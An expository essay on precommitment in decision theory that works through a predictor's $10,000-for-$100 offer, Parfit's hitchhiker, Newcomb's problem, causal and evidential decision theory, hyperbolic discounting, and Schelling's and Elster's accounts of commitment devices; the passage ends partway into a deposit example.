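# Precommitment in decision theory: $10,000 today for $100 tomorrow, and whether a rational agent can bind its future self

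## The offer of $10,000 today for $100 tomorrow

Precommitment is acting now to settle what one will do later, usually because one expects to prefer something else when the time comes. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot of the Sirens. Someone trying to give up smoking might leave $500 with a friend, who keeps the money if the smoker has another cigarette. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. The textbook rational agent works out what each option is likely to bring and takes the best one. Such an agent seems to have little need for precommitment, but it may have a use for it because in some situations always taking the best available option leaves it poorer, and it can foresee this.

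A predictor with a good record of foreseeing people's choices pays you $10,000 today if and only if it predicts that you will pay it $100 when it asks tomorrow. It decides today, based on what it knows about you, and can't take the money back. Tomorrow it asks for the $100, and you can refuse. No court will enforce the payment, nobody else will hear about it, and you will never deal with this predictor again. You care only about how much money you end up with. The exact sums are illustrative.

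The predictor asks for the $100 only if it has already paid you the $10,000. (In a related puzzle with the same two sums, *Counterfactual Mugging*, a coin toss comes first and the request goes to people who did not get the money.) If the predictor expects you to refuse, you get no money and no request, so its forecast is about what you would have done with the $10,000 in your pocket. That gives four possible results:

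| | Predictor expects you to pay | Predictor expects you to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| You would pay | $9,900 | $0 |
| You would refuse | $10,000 | $0 |

A good predictor puts most people on the table's diagonal, where payers get $9,900 and refusers get nothing. Refusing looks best when the outcomes are compared one column at a time, because it is worth $100 more in the left column and makes no difference in the right. But the $10,000 in the lower left corner goes only to someone the predictor misjudged.

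### How good the predictor has to be

Let p be the probability that the predictor reads you correctly, whether you are someone who would pay or someone who would refuse. A payer gets $9,900 when the predictor is right and nothing when it is wrong, because a predictor that takes you for a refuser never asks for the $100 either. A refuser gets nothing when the predictor is right and $10,000 when it is wrong. So on average:

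- a payer gets 9,900p
- a refuser gets 10,000(1 − p)

The payer has the higher expected value when 9,900p is greater than 10,000 − 10,000p, where p is the predictor's accuracy. This requires p to be greater than 10,000/19,900, or about 0.5025, which is slightly better than a coin flip. At 51 per cent accuracy, the payer expects $5,049 and the refuser $4,900. At 99 per cent, the payer expects $9,801 and the refuser $100.

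The required accuracy is this low because the payment is small relative to the prize. For a prize B and a payment c, being a payer is the better bet when the predictor's accuracy exceeds B/(2B − c). That threshold would be two in three for a payment of $5,000 and ten in eleven for a payment of $9,000.

The predictor has to be accurate for payers and refusers separately. Suppose 99 people in 100 would pay. A predictor that gives $10,000 to everybody is then right 99 per cent of the time, but every refuser collects. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, imposes the same condition on the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle of this family, because what matters there too is the predictor's skill, whatever the mix of people who turn up.

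Lenders make forecasts of roughly this kind for a living. A blog post, *Newcomb’s Paradox occurs in real life* (2026), takes a borrower who gets $1,000 now and owes $1,200 at the end of the year, from a lender who turns away anyone it expects to default. The money comes first and the repayment later, as in the offer, and the lender gets by with moderately good predictions. The fit is loose in one respect. A defaulter may face a lawsuit, debt collectors and a ruined credit record, as the post acknowledges, and those give a borrower reasons to repay that the offer leaves out. (A lender also makes a profit on the people who repay. Why the predictor should want to lose $9,900 on every payer is anybody's guess.)

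### Reasoning backwards from tomorrow

Suppose an agent always does whatever will leave it with the most money, and knows this about itself. If the predictor asks for $100 tomorrow, the agent must already have the $10,000. Paying would leave it with $9,900 and refusing would leave it with $10,000, so it would refuse. The predictor can follow this reasoning today, so it foresees the refusal and pays nothing. The agent can follow it too, so it knows before the predictor announces anything that it will get nothing.

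The agent would gladly promise to pay, since giving up $100 to get $10,000 is a very good deal. But a promise alone doesn't change tomorrow's payoffs. Keeping it will cost $100 and breaking it will cost nothing, so the promise is not credible, meaning that nobody has good reason to expect the agent to keep it.

The best-known version of this argument is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. But he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying": he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying the reward would be worse for him. He knows he would break the promise, and the stranger can tell, so the stranger leaves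 him in the desert for the night.

The stranded man would get home if he could decide, by the roadside, to keep his promise. But Parfit argues that "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." The man can make the decision only if he believes he will stop being never self-denying, and if that belief is true, he is no longer the sort of agent the argument was about.

Later writers turned the stranded driver into a hitchhiker dying of thirst and named the case Parfit's hitchhiker. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Academian and Heighn quote a version in which the driver wants $100 from a cash machine once they reach town. They describe the problem as giving up something later to gain something earlier, which is also the order of events in the offer. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces still raises the problem, if a moderate change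 in your chance of survival is worth more to you than the fare.

Unlike the predictor in the offer, the driver judges whether the traveller is sincere, not whether he will actually pay. A traveller who sincerely but wrongly believed he would pay might get the ride, but a predictor who foresaw that he wouldn't pay would give him nothing. The two cases are equivalent only for agents who know what they will do, which is why Parfit includes that knowledge in his story.

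### Two choices that sound like the offer

"$10,000 today for $100 tomorrow" can suggest a choice between receiving $10,000 today and receiving $100 tomorrow. That choice poses no dilemma, however patient you are, because the larger sum also comes sooner and nothing depends on what you do tomorrow.

It can also suggest a version in which the predictor pays you $10,000 today only if it foresees that you will turn down a free $100 tomorrow. This version does have the structure of the offer, since turning down $100 is the same loss as paying $100, though the two may not feel the same. Suppose the $100 is offered only to people who received the $10,000. Then someone who turns it down ends up with $10,000, someone who fools the predictor and takes it ends up with $10,100, and someone the predictor foresaw would take it gets nothing. The threshold for p is still about 0.5025.

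### Causal and evidential decision theory

So far, the agent that refuses has been one that takes whatever money is within reach. The two standard theories of rational choice also lead to refusal, but for different reasons.

Both theories rank acts by expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, which in the offer is just dollars. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

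EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here A is the act and the sum runs over the possible states S of the world. The theories interpret the "if" differently. In evidential decision theory (EDT), it means the ordinary conditional probability of S on learning that one has done A, so the best act is the one that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. In causal decision theory (CDT), only the act's influence counts, so the best act is the one with the best expected effects, and a state the act cannot influence has the same probability whatever one does. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the next toss will come up heads, but does not cause it to.

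CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay the $100 tomorrow, because by then you already know that the predictor paid you. Under CDT, handing over $100 cannot cause a payment that happened the day before, so paying only loses you $100. Under EDT, paying might have been strong evidence that the predictor had paid if you didn't already have the $10,000. Since you do, the probability that it paid is 1 whichever act you choose. Under both theories, the expected utility of paying is $9,900 and that of refusing is $10,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) applies the same reasoning to the hitchhiker: followers of CDT and EDT would both keep their money once in the city, and neither can honestly say otherwise, so the driver leaves them in the desert.

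Followers of the two theories choose differently if they cannot see the money. Suppose the predictor asks everybody for the $100, and the $10,000 either goes or doesn't go into an account whose balance stays hidden until you have decided whether to pay. If the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, the expected utility of paying on EDT is 0.95 × 10,000 − 100, or $9,400, against $500 for refusing, so a follower of EDT pays. A follower of CDT still refuses, because the balance is already fixed and keeping the $100 leaves you $100 better off either way.

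### Newcomb's problem

Replacing the hidden account with a closed box gives Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

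The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works the sums in pounds for a predictor you trust at 95 per cent. On EDT, taking one box has an expected utility of 950,000 and taking both has 51,000. On CDT, the predictor's accuracy doesn't matter, because the contents are already fixed and both boxes together always hold 1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The textbook adds that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted you to do well would tell you to take both, whatever she saw, so you may as well follow her advice without hearing it. People who favour one box point out that one-boxers leave rich. The textbook replies on behalf of two-boxers that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but not because they bought the ticket.

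Neal notes that 57 years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus. He argues for taking both boxes with any predictor that someone could build today, but makes an exception for a nearly perfect one, which he thinks would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. Choosers then couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation, and since the simulated choice causes the box to be full or empty, even CDT would favour taking one box. The same doubt could arise in the offer if the predictor worked by simulating you with the $10,000 in hand. The conclusion that a follower of CDT would refuse to pay the $100 depends on the assumption that you know you are the real person.

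Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem is closer to the offer. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put in the million only if it foresaw that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. When you see them full, EDT recommends taking both, as CDT does. As in the offer, you already know that the prediction went in your favor, so your choice can't give you better news about it. Taking the $1,000 corresponds to refusing to pay the $100, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the dilemma "precisely equivalent" to the choice of whether to pay the driver. They also observe that the most common view is that one should take both transparent boxes, while many people feel that one should pay the driver. They suspect that the framing explains the difference, since the hitchhiker story involves a death and a rescuer to betray, while the boxes contain only cash. That seems right,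 and it is a reason to work with the offer, where nobody's life is at stake and it is doubtful whether you owe the predictor anything.

Followers of both theories would act differently if they could act sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in the transparent case, either would bind itself to leave the $1,000 behind if it had notice before the predictor made its forecast. Yudkowsky (2010) had already made this point about the ordinary problem in *Timeless Decision Theory*. An irrevocable resolution to take one box, made early enough, causes the predictor to put the million in, so even a follower of CDT has reason to make it. In the offer, binding yourself today to hand over the $100 would help cause the $10,000 payment and would also be evidence that you will receive it. Under two newer theories, functional decision theory and updateless decision theory, the agent pays without binding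 itself.

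## Why the later self may refuse

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when it wants its later self to do one thing but that later self will choose another. In the offer, you want today to be someone who hands over $100 tomorrow, but tomorrow you will want to keep the money. Such conflicts can arise because tastes change as a date gets closer, incentives lapse, new information arrives, or some attitudes to risk make a gamble look different once part of it is over. The source matters because a remedy for one may not work for another. More patience might help a smoker who wants to quit, but a perfectly patient agent would still refuse to pay the predictor.

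Your earlier and later selves conflict only if the earlier self, picturing exactly the situation you are now in, wants you to act differently in it. If you plan a picnic and call it off because of rain, you have changed your plan without any conflict, because your earlier self would also have wanted you to stay at home in the rain.

### Tastes that change as a date gets closer

The economic theory of commitment began with the study of changing tastes. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) imagined someone deciding how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time. He asked whether this person would stick to the plan that looked best at the start if they were free to reconsider it later and nothing unexpected had happened.

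Whether the later self refuses depends on why the person cares more about some dates than others. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne next September 26. He might value it more because that day is his birthday, or he might value it more or less depending on how far away the day is. The birthday counts for the same amount whenever he thinks about it, but a weight that depends on delay changes as the date gets nearer.

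Let λ(D) be the weight an agent gives to a satisfaction that is D days away. Today, in dividing its spending between day 10 and day 11, the agent compares λ(10) with λ(11). When day 10 arrives, the same two dates carry the weights λ(0) and λ(1). The agent will keep to its original division only if the ratio between the weights is still the same:

λ(11)/λ(10) = λ(1)/λ(0)

The agent will never revise any plan only if the same holds for every pair of dates. Each extra day of delay must then shrink the weight by a constant factor k, so λ(D) = k^D. This is exponential discounting, and Strotz proved that no other way of discounting by delay keeps plans stable.

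Suppose an agent values an amount A, due in D days, at A/(1 + D). It can choose either $100 on day 10 or $150 on day 11.

| When it compares them | $100 on day 10 | $150 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/11 = 9.1 | 150/12 = 12.5 |
| Day 9 | 100/2 = 50 | 150/3 = 50 |
| Day 10 | 100/1 = 100 | 150/2 = 75 |

Ten days before the $100 is due, the agent prefers to wait for the $150. One day before, it is indifferent, and on the day itself it takes the $100. An exponential discounter, however impatient, never reverses its preference in this way. When the $100 is D days away, it values the $100 at 100k^D and the $150 at 150k^(D+1), which is always 1.5k times as much. It therefore always prefers the $150 if k is above two-thirds and the $100 if k is below two-thirds.

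The formula in the table is a simple case of hyperbolic discounting, in which a day's delay costs a lot when it is imminent and little when it is far off. Psychologists first used curves of this family to describe how animals choose between rewards. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used an approximation that is easier to calculate with, and many economists now use it too. In this present-bias or beta-delta model, an agent at time t maximizes

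u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + δ³u(t+3) + …]

where u is the utility it gets in each period. The factor δ is ordinary exponential discounting, and β, when it is less than 1, is an extra markdown on everything that isn't happening now. Laibson drew the curve with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, which gives weights of 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582 for the first four periods. Waiting one period from now costs about 40 per cent of the value, while waiting one period longer for something already in the future costs 1 per cent.

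In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) give the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. Asked in February, nearly everyone would choose April 1, but when that day came, many would put the job off. In the beta-delta model with δ = 1, the February self multiplies both costs by β and so prefers seven hours. The April 1 self compares seven hours now with eight hours multiplied by β, and postpones the job if β is below seven-eighths.

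*Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* (Rasmusen, 2008) argues that hyperbolic discounting leads people to reverse their plans only because they measure time from a moving present. Someone who attached hyperbolic weights to fixed calendar dates, and kept them, would have no reason to reverse a plan.

### Incentives that lapse

Your preferences are the same today and tomorrow. You would rather end up with $10,000 than $9,900, and with $9,900 than nothing. Today, anything that committed you to paying would also affect the predictor's forecast, and so whether you get the $10,000. By tomorrow the predictor has made its forecast and handed over the money, so paying would only cost you $100.

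A shop that promises free repairs to sell a washing machine is in a similar position after the sale, if breaking the promise would have no legal consequences and wouldn't hurt its reputation. The promise helped make the sale, but doing the repairs would now only cost the shop money.

The later self's refusal doesn't depend on impatience. An agent with the hyperbolic weights in the table would count tomorrow's $100 payment as only $50 today, which would make it slightly more willing to agree, but it would still refuse to pay tomorrow. An agent that doesn't discount at all would also agree today and refuse tomorrow. The $100 will be paid only if something replaces the lapsed incentive or removes the option of refusing.

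The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes related problems, called autonomous benefit cases, in which an agent gains from forming an intention but not from carrying it out. The offer differs slightly because the predictor pays based on what you will do, regardless of what you intend today.

### Information that arrives

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's knowledge changes. Omega, an honest being that can predict what you would do, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and got tails, so it asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

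Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and being someone who would refuse is worth nothing. After tails, paying loses you $100. The sums are those of the offer, but it is harder to feel the pull of paying. Someone who pays the predictor has already had $10,000 and finishes $9,900 ahead. Someone who pays Omega is $100 down for good, and the $10,000 was for a toss that came out the other way.

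An agent that learns something new usually still agrees with its earlier self, as in the example of the rain and the picnic. This coin toss is different because Omega pays you on heads only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, you care about both results, and being willing to pay $100 on tails gives you a chance at $10,000 on heads. Once you see tails, that chance is no longer of any use to you.

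*Counterfactual Mugging* adds that you hear about the arrangement only after the coin has landed. You would have taken the earlier point of view if you had known, but you never actually held it. That point of view also depends on what else you thought might happen. A commenter on the post invented a rival being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. Suppose you expect to meet one of the two, with probability q that it is No-mega. Being a payer is worth 4,950(1 − q) and being a refuser is worth 10,000q, so paying is the better policy only while q is below about 0.33.

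### Attitudes to risk and circular preferences

Dynamic inconsistency can also come from the way an agent ranks gambles. Expected utility theory includes a rule called the independence axiom. If you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a gamble with some chance of X, and otherwise Z, to one with the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z. Because both gambles include the same chance of Z, it shouldn't affect the choice.

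In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that break this rule and defended the people who make them. *The Allais Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses these sums:

- 1A: $24,000 for certain
- 1B: a 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing
- 2A: a 34 per cent chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing
- 2B: a 33 per cent chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing

Most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. But 2A is the same as a 34 per cent chance of playing 1A, and 2B is the same as a 34 per cent chance of playing 1B, so someone who prefers 1A should also prefer 2A. No utilities for the three amounts of money yield both popular choices, so the fact that an extra $3,000 means less to a richer person can't explain them.

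Yudkowsky turns the two choices into a single game played over time. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at 12:05, a switch decides whether you get 1A or 1B. The switch starts at A. Before noon you are in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, and you prefer 2B, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. The die shows 12, so the game continues. Now you are choosing between 1A and 1B, and you prefer 1A, so you pay another penny to move the switch back to A. You have spent two pennies, and the switch is where it started.

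Some commenters reply that certainty is worth paying for, and one would happily spend both pennies. Another points out that anyone who knew they would move the switch back wouldn't pay the first penny. That seems right, and it saves the money. But the switch then stays at A, even though the person preferred B before noon, so their earlier and later selves still disagree.

An agent can even defeat its own plans without any new information or change of taste. Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", which *Dynamic Choice* also discusses, wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Once a week he can go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go up by one. His preferences are circular, because he would still rather stay at 0 than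 finish at 1,000, where the pain is excruciating. If he plans to stop at 20, he will prefer 21 when he gets there.

### Naive and sophisticated choosers

How agents handle these conflicts depends partly on whether they foresee them. Strotz thought that people who don't recognize the problem become spendthrifts who keep planning to start saving later. Those who do recognize it can precommit, or they can follow a strategy he called consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those they will actually carry out.

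Economists now call the two types naive and sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin define a naive person as one who believes her future selves will share her present preferences, and a sophisticated person as one who knows exactly what her future selves will prefer. They think real people are a mixture of the two. People pay for ways to restrict themselves, which makes sense only if they expect their later selves to want something different, but they also keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lack today.

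The usual way to predict what a sophisticated person will do is to treat her selves at different times as players in a game, each in control for one period. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) solves this game backwards from the last period. Each self makes its best choice given what it correctly expects the later selves to do, and there is only one solution unless a self has two or more equally good choices.

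O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of an unpleasant job illustrates the method. Suppose the job takes seven hours on April 1 and an hour longer for each fortnight's delay, up to ten hours at the deadline on May 13. The person has a β of 0.85 and does not otherwise discount the future.

If she is naive, on April 1 she compares seven hours now with eight hours in two weeks, which count as 6.8, and she puts the job off, believing she will do it then. On April 15 she compares eight hours now with nine later, which count as 7.65, and puts it off again. On April 29 she compares nine hours now with ten later, which count as 8.5, so she waits again and works ten hours at the deadline.

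If she is sophisticated, she reasons backward. She knows that she would postpone the job on April 29, so waiting on April 15 would mean ten hours of work in May. On April 15 those ten hours count as 8.5, which is worse than eight hours at once, so she would do the job then. Knowing this, she can safely put it off on April 1. She works eight hours, two fewer than her naive counterpart and one more than somebody with no present bias.

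O'Donoghue and Rabin find that when the reward is immediate and the cost comes later, sophisticated people can do worse than naive ones. A sophisticated person foresees that she will give in to temptation near the end, so she has less reason to hold out just before then, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the present. A naive person may hold out longer because she overestimates her future restraint.

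Foresight alone doesn't change what you get from the offer. A naive chooser sincerely believes today that she will pay tomorrow, but the predictor foresees that she won't and gives her nothing. A sophisticated chooser knows she would refuse to pay, so she correctly expects to get nothing. Consistent planning doesn't help her either, because she wouldn't carry out any plan that includes paying.

The difference is that the sophisticated chooser has a reason to look for a precommitment device. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, she should be willing to spend up to $9,701 today on something that would make her pay tomorrow, since that is the difference between $9,801 and $100. The naive chooser wouldn't spend a cent, because she thinks she will pay anyway. (A resolute chooser, who carries out a plan regardless, would pay without a device, if people can really choose in that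 way.)

### Whether the later preference is a mistake

Strotz doubted that an outsider could say which of a person's successive selves should prevail, even though the earlier self made its plan calmly and from a distance. He compared these selves to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, each with his own favourites. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in being at odds with oneself over time, as long as one takes the conflict into account. In practice, he suggested trusting people's decisions about the years after next more than their decisions about the present.

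O'Donoghue and Rabin think the natural standard in most situations is a "long-run perspective", meaning what you would now wish for your future behaviour as a whole. But most of their comparisons don't rely on it, because one outcome is, roughly speaking, better from every point of view the person ever takes, so there is no need to choose which self's preferences should count.

An apparent clash of preferences may sometimes be an ordinary error. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested whether the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money comes from the difficulty of working out what a delayed payment is worth. The pattern was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or were unsure of their answers, and it grew when the experimenters made the problems more complex. It also appeared, almost unchanged, in calculations of similar difficulty that involved no delay. The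 working-paper version, *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023), concludes that people with exponential discounting would still make hyperbolic choices by mistake. This is good evidence that hyperbolic choices about money needn't reflect hyperbolic preferences, but it is weaker evidence about a smoker's desire for a cigarette now.

The mistake might also be a false belief. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) models dynamically consistent borrowers whose impatience varies at random and who plan for each level of it. But a borrower who is certain he will be patient, and turns out not to be, has the same preferences and beliefs as a fully naive present-biased one. If he has misjudged the odds without breaking any plan, it is less clear that his borrowing should be judged by the preferences of a patient long-run self.

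The best-known argument that some discounting is irrational is that it leaves an agent open to exploitation. In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) describes Alice, who expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday, with Wednesday close, she values it at only 0.2.

On Monday somebody offers her 30 Thursday units for 20 of her Wednesday units. She values the 30 as much as 24 Wednesday units, so she accepts. On Tuesday she can trade 40 Thursday units for 10 Wednesday units. She now values the 40 only as much as 8 Wednesday units, so she accepts again. She ends up with 50 units on each day, 10 fewer per day than she started with.

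Ahmed notes that she would accept both trades even if she foresaw them. The table shows how she would value each possible result on each day, in Wednesday units.

| Trades she accepts | Wednesday | Thursday | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 108 | 72 |
| Monday's only | 40 | 90 | 112 | 58 |
| Tuesday's only | 70 | 20 | 86 | 74 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

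On Monday, Alice can foresee that she will accept Tuesday's trade whatever she does now. She is therefore choosing between both trades, worth 90, and Tuesday's alone, worth 86, so she accepts Monday's. Foresight keeps the agent in Allais's game from losing pennies, but it doesn't prevent Alice's loss. She needs a way to bind herself, and on Monday she would give up as many as 22 Wednesday units to make Tuesday's trade impossible.

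Podgorski (2024), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, accepts that Alice loses out but doubts that this makes her irrational. The argument assumes that she discounts the same way on Tuesday as on Monday (stationarity). If she became more patient in the right way, she would refuse Tuesday's trade. Ahmed thinks it would be odd for patience to depend on how long one has already lived. Podgorski replies that a pattern can be permissible even if nothing requires it.

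He also points out that the argument would make too many changes of preference irrational. Someone who prefers apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday will pay on Monday to swap an orange for an apple, then pay on Tuesday to swap back. Someone who cared most about a career when young and about family later might make similar trades, and few people think that change irrational. Others object that Alice never controls both trades at once. If she could decide both on Monday, she would accept the first and refuse the second.

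These replies seem strong enough to show that being exploitable does not by itself make an agent irrational. They do not refute the practical point, since both of Alice's selves would rather have had neither trade than both.

Parfit offered a positive case for caring less about the distant future. You will share fewer memories, beliefs and character traits with your distant self than with your near one, and he argued that it can be rational to care less about someone with whom you have less in common. Ahmed answers that this justifies the wrong kind of discounting, because the rate isn't constant. Suppose half of your connections to your present self are memories, half of which fade each year, and the other half are traits that never change. You keep 75 per cent of the connections after one year and 62.5 per cent after two, so the first year's delay multiplies your concern by 0.75 and the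 second year's by about 0.83. If you apply this same pattern afresh each year, you can be exploited as Alice was. Podgorski raises a different worry, that forgetting your past doesn't make a painful operation hurt you any less.

Both selves want the same thing in the offer, so these disputes about taste don't arise. If the predictor is accurate, they also agree that it is better to be a payer than a refuser. They wouldn't agree in counterfactual mugging, because someone who has seen tails is $100 better off as a refuser. But even in the offer they agree only about which sort of person to be, and tomorrow's self still gains by keeping the $100.

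## Devices that bind: how they work and whether people use them

Tomorrow's self gains $100 by refusing to pay the predictor. Today's self can take that gain away by making refusal impossible or by making it cost more than $100. A precommitment device is anything outside the later deliberation that removes an option or attaches a penalty to it, such as the $500 that the smoker leaves with a friend. A resolution to refuse the next cigarette doesn't qualify, because her later self can reconsider it.

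In *Ulysses Revisited*, the political theorist Jon Elster grants that most people would rather have more money and more options, then turns to the exceptions. Giving up an option makes sense only if having it does harm. An option can harm you because you will take it when the time comes, which is the smoker's problem, or because someone else expects you to take it. In the $10,000 offer, the option of refusing to pay the $100 harms you in the second way.

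### Kinds of device

Some devices remove an option. The ropes that held Ulysses to the mast kept him from steering, though he could still shout. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), which began the study of commitment as a tactic, gives more everyday examples. A time lock on a bank vault protects both the staff and the money, because a robber gains nothing by threatening people who cannot open the door. Similarly, some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks.

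A penalty, such as the smoker's $500, leaves the option open but makes it more expensive. An agent can also hand the choice to someone else. If a company's board authorizes a buyer to spend at most $16,000 and will not meet again for months, the buyer cannot give in to a seller who wants more. Whoever takes over the choice may also have different incentives. Schelling points out that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to maintain for the next accident.

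A reputation can be the stake. Union leaders who tell their members that $2 an hour is within reach may lose their posts if they settle for $1.60, and the management knows it. This works only if both the demand and the final settlement are public, because otherwise nobody can hold the leaders to the demand.

Three of these methods would work for this offer. You could set up a bank transfer that you can't cancel and that sends the predictor $100 when it asks. You could also leave a deposit with a friend, or give a lawyer $100 and firm instructions. An agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure could use that method too. Reputation wouldn't help, because nobody will hear whether you paid.

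Besides having himself tied to the mast, Ulysses told his crew to ignore any order to untie him and blocked their ears with wax. *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc 2026), an essay on self-binding, opens with the question of how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. A crew would normally obey the captain's latest order, but these shipmates have a reason not to, because Ulysses told them beforehand what he would say and why they should ignore it. Their decision would be harder if the ship caught fire and he shouted to be let down. The friend holding the smoker's $500 faces the same difficulty when the smoker asks for it back with a good excuse.

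### Binding yourself to influence someone else

Schelling published his essay on negotiators in the same year that Strotz published his on people who abandon their own plans. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school, when he had read reviews of the founding book on game theory but not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work.

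His main example is a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller knows he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would rather walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept it.

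The seller could have made a similar bet first, and if both bet, there is no sale. Dutta (2024) formally models this contest, allowing each side to back down at a cost. The two sides either make compatible demands and settle at once, or make incompatible demands and wait until one of them concedes.

The offer is less of a contest, because the predictor isn't holding out for better terms. You need to be able to make a promise that it can rely on. Schelling illustrates the value of this with the right to be sued, which law textbooks list among the privileges of corporations. A company that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow. He also describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to free his victim. The victim would gladly promise not to go to the police, but has no way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess to something shameful,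 or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other. Parfit's stranded driver has the same difficulty as the victim, and would have got home if he had had something to leave with the stranger as security.

Schelling also recommends splitting a risky exchange into small steps, so that neither side has much to lose at any point and both stand to gain from continuing. This wouldn't make the offer work, even if the predictor split it into a hundred exchanges of $100 for $1. You would have no reason to pay the last dollar, so the predictor would foresee your refusal and withhold the last $100. You would then gain nothing by paying the ninety-ninth dollar either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier payment.

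### Elster's doubts about constitutions

A country can seem to tie itself to the mast when it adopts a constitution that later parliaments cannot easily change. The comparison is old, and Elster's chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza on the Persians, who worshipped their kings as gods but gave them no power to repeal established laws. Elster had argued in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) that an electorate can protect itself from its own impulses in this way, for instance by letting a central bank set interest rates.

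Elster later changed his mind. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he traces the change to a comment by the historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that politicians who talk of self-binding are always trying to tie somebody else's hands. Elster thinks this goes too far but is closer to the truth than his earlier view. He adds that Ulysses tied himself up but put the wax in other people's ears.

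The doubt seems well founded. A majority that expects to lose the next election has an obvious motive, unrelated to weakness of will, to put its favourite laws out of the winners' reach. Ulysses' ropes are easy to accept because he asked to be tied up himself, whereas a founding generation binds its grandchildren. A constitution is also a weaker device than it looks, because a country rarely has an outside party to enforce its commitment, as someone holding a deposit would. The people who would gain by breaking the rules often run the institutions that are supposed to enforce them.

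Elster also separates people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use, and he notes that anger can be either. Some people take precautions against losing their temper, while others let themselves become short-tempered because it helps them get their way. It helps because someone known for a bad temper can make credible threats that a calm person couldn't.

### A deposit in the offer

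Suppose that today, before the predictor makes its forecast, you give a friend $150. The friend will return it unless the predictor asks you for the $100 and you refuse. Tomorrow, with the $10,000 in hand, you have two options:

- pay, and finish with 10,000 − 100 = $9,900
- refuse, and finish with 10,000 − 150 = $9,850

With the deposit in place, paying leaves you $50 better off than refusing. A follower of CDT pays because handing over the $100 causes the friend to return the $150, and a follower of EDT pays too. You don't need to become more honest or adopt a different theory of choice. Any deposit above $100 would work, but a $99 deposit would not, because refusing would still be a dollar cheaper.

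You get the deposit back if you pay the $100, so the device costs only the fee for setting it up. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about people without a device, but can see a device and work out what it will make them do. If you would refuse to pay and have no device, your expected gain is $1,000. With the deposit in place, you get $9,900 for certain, less the fee, so any fee below $8,900 is worth paying.

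That calculation assumes that the predictor knows about the deposit. The table compares it with two other possibilities.

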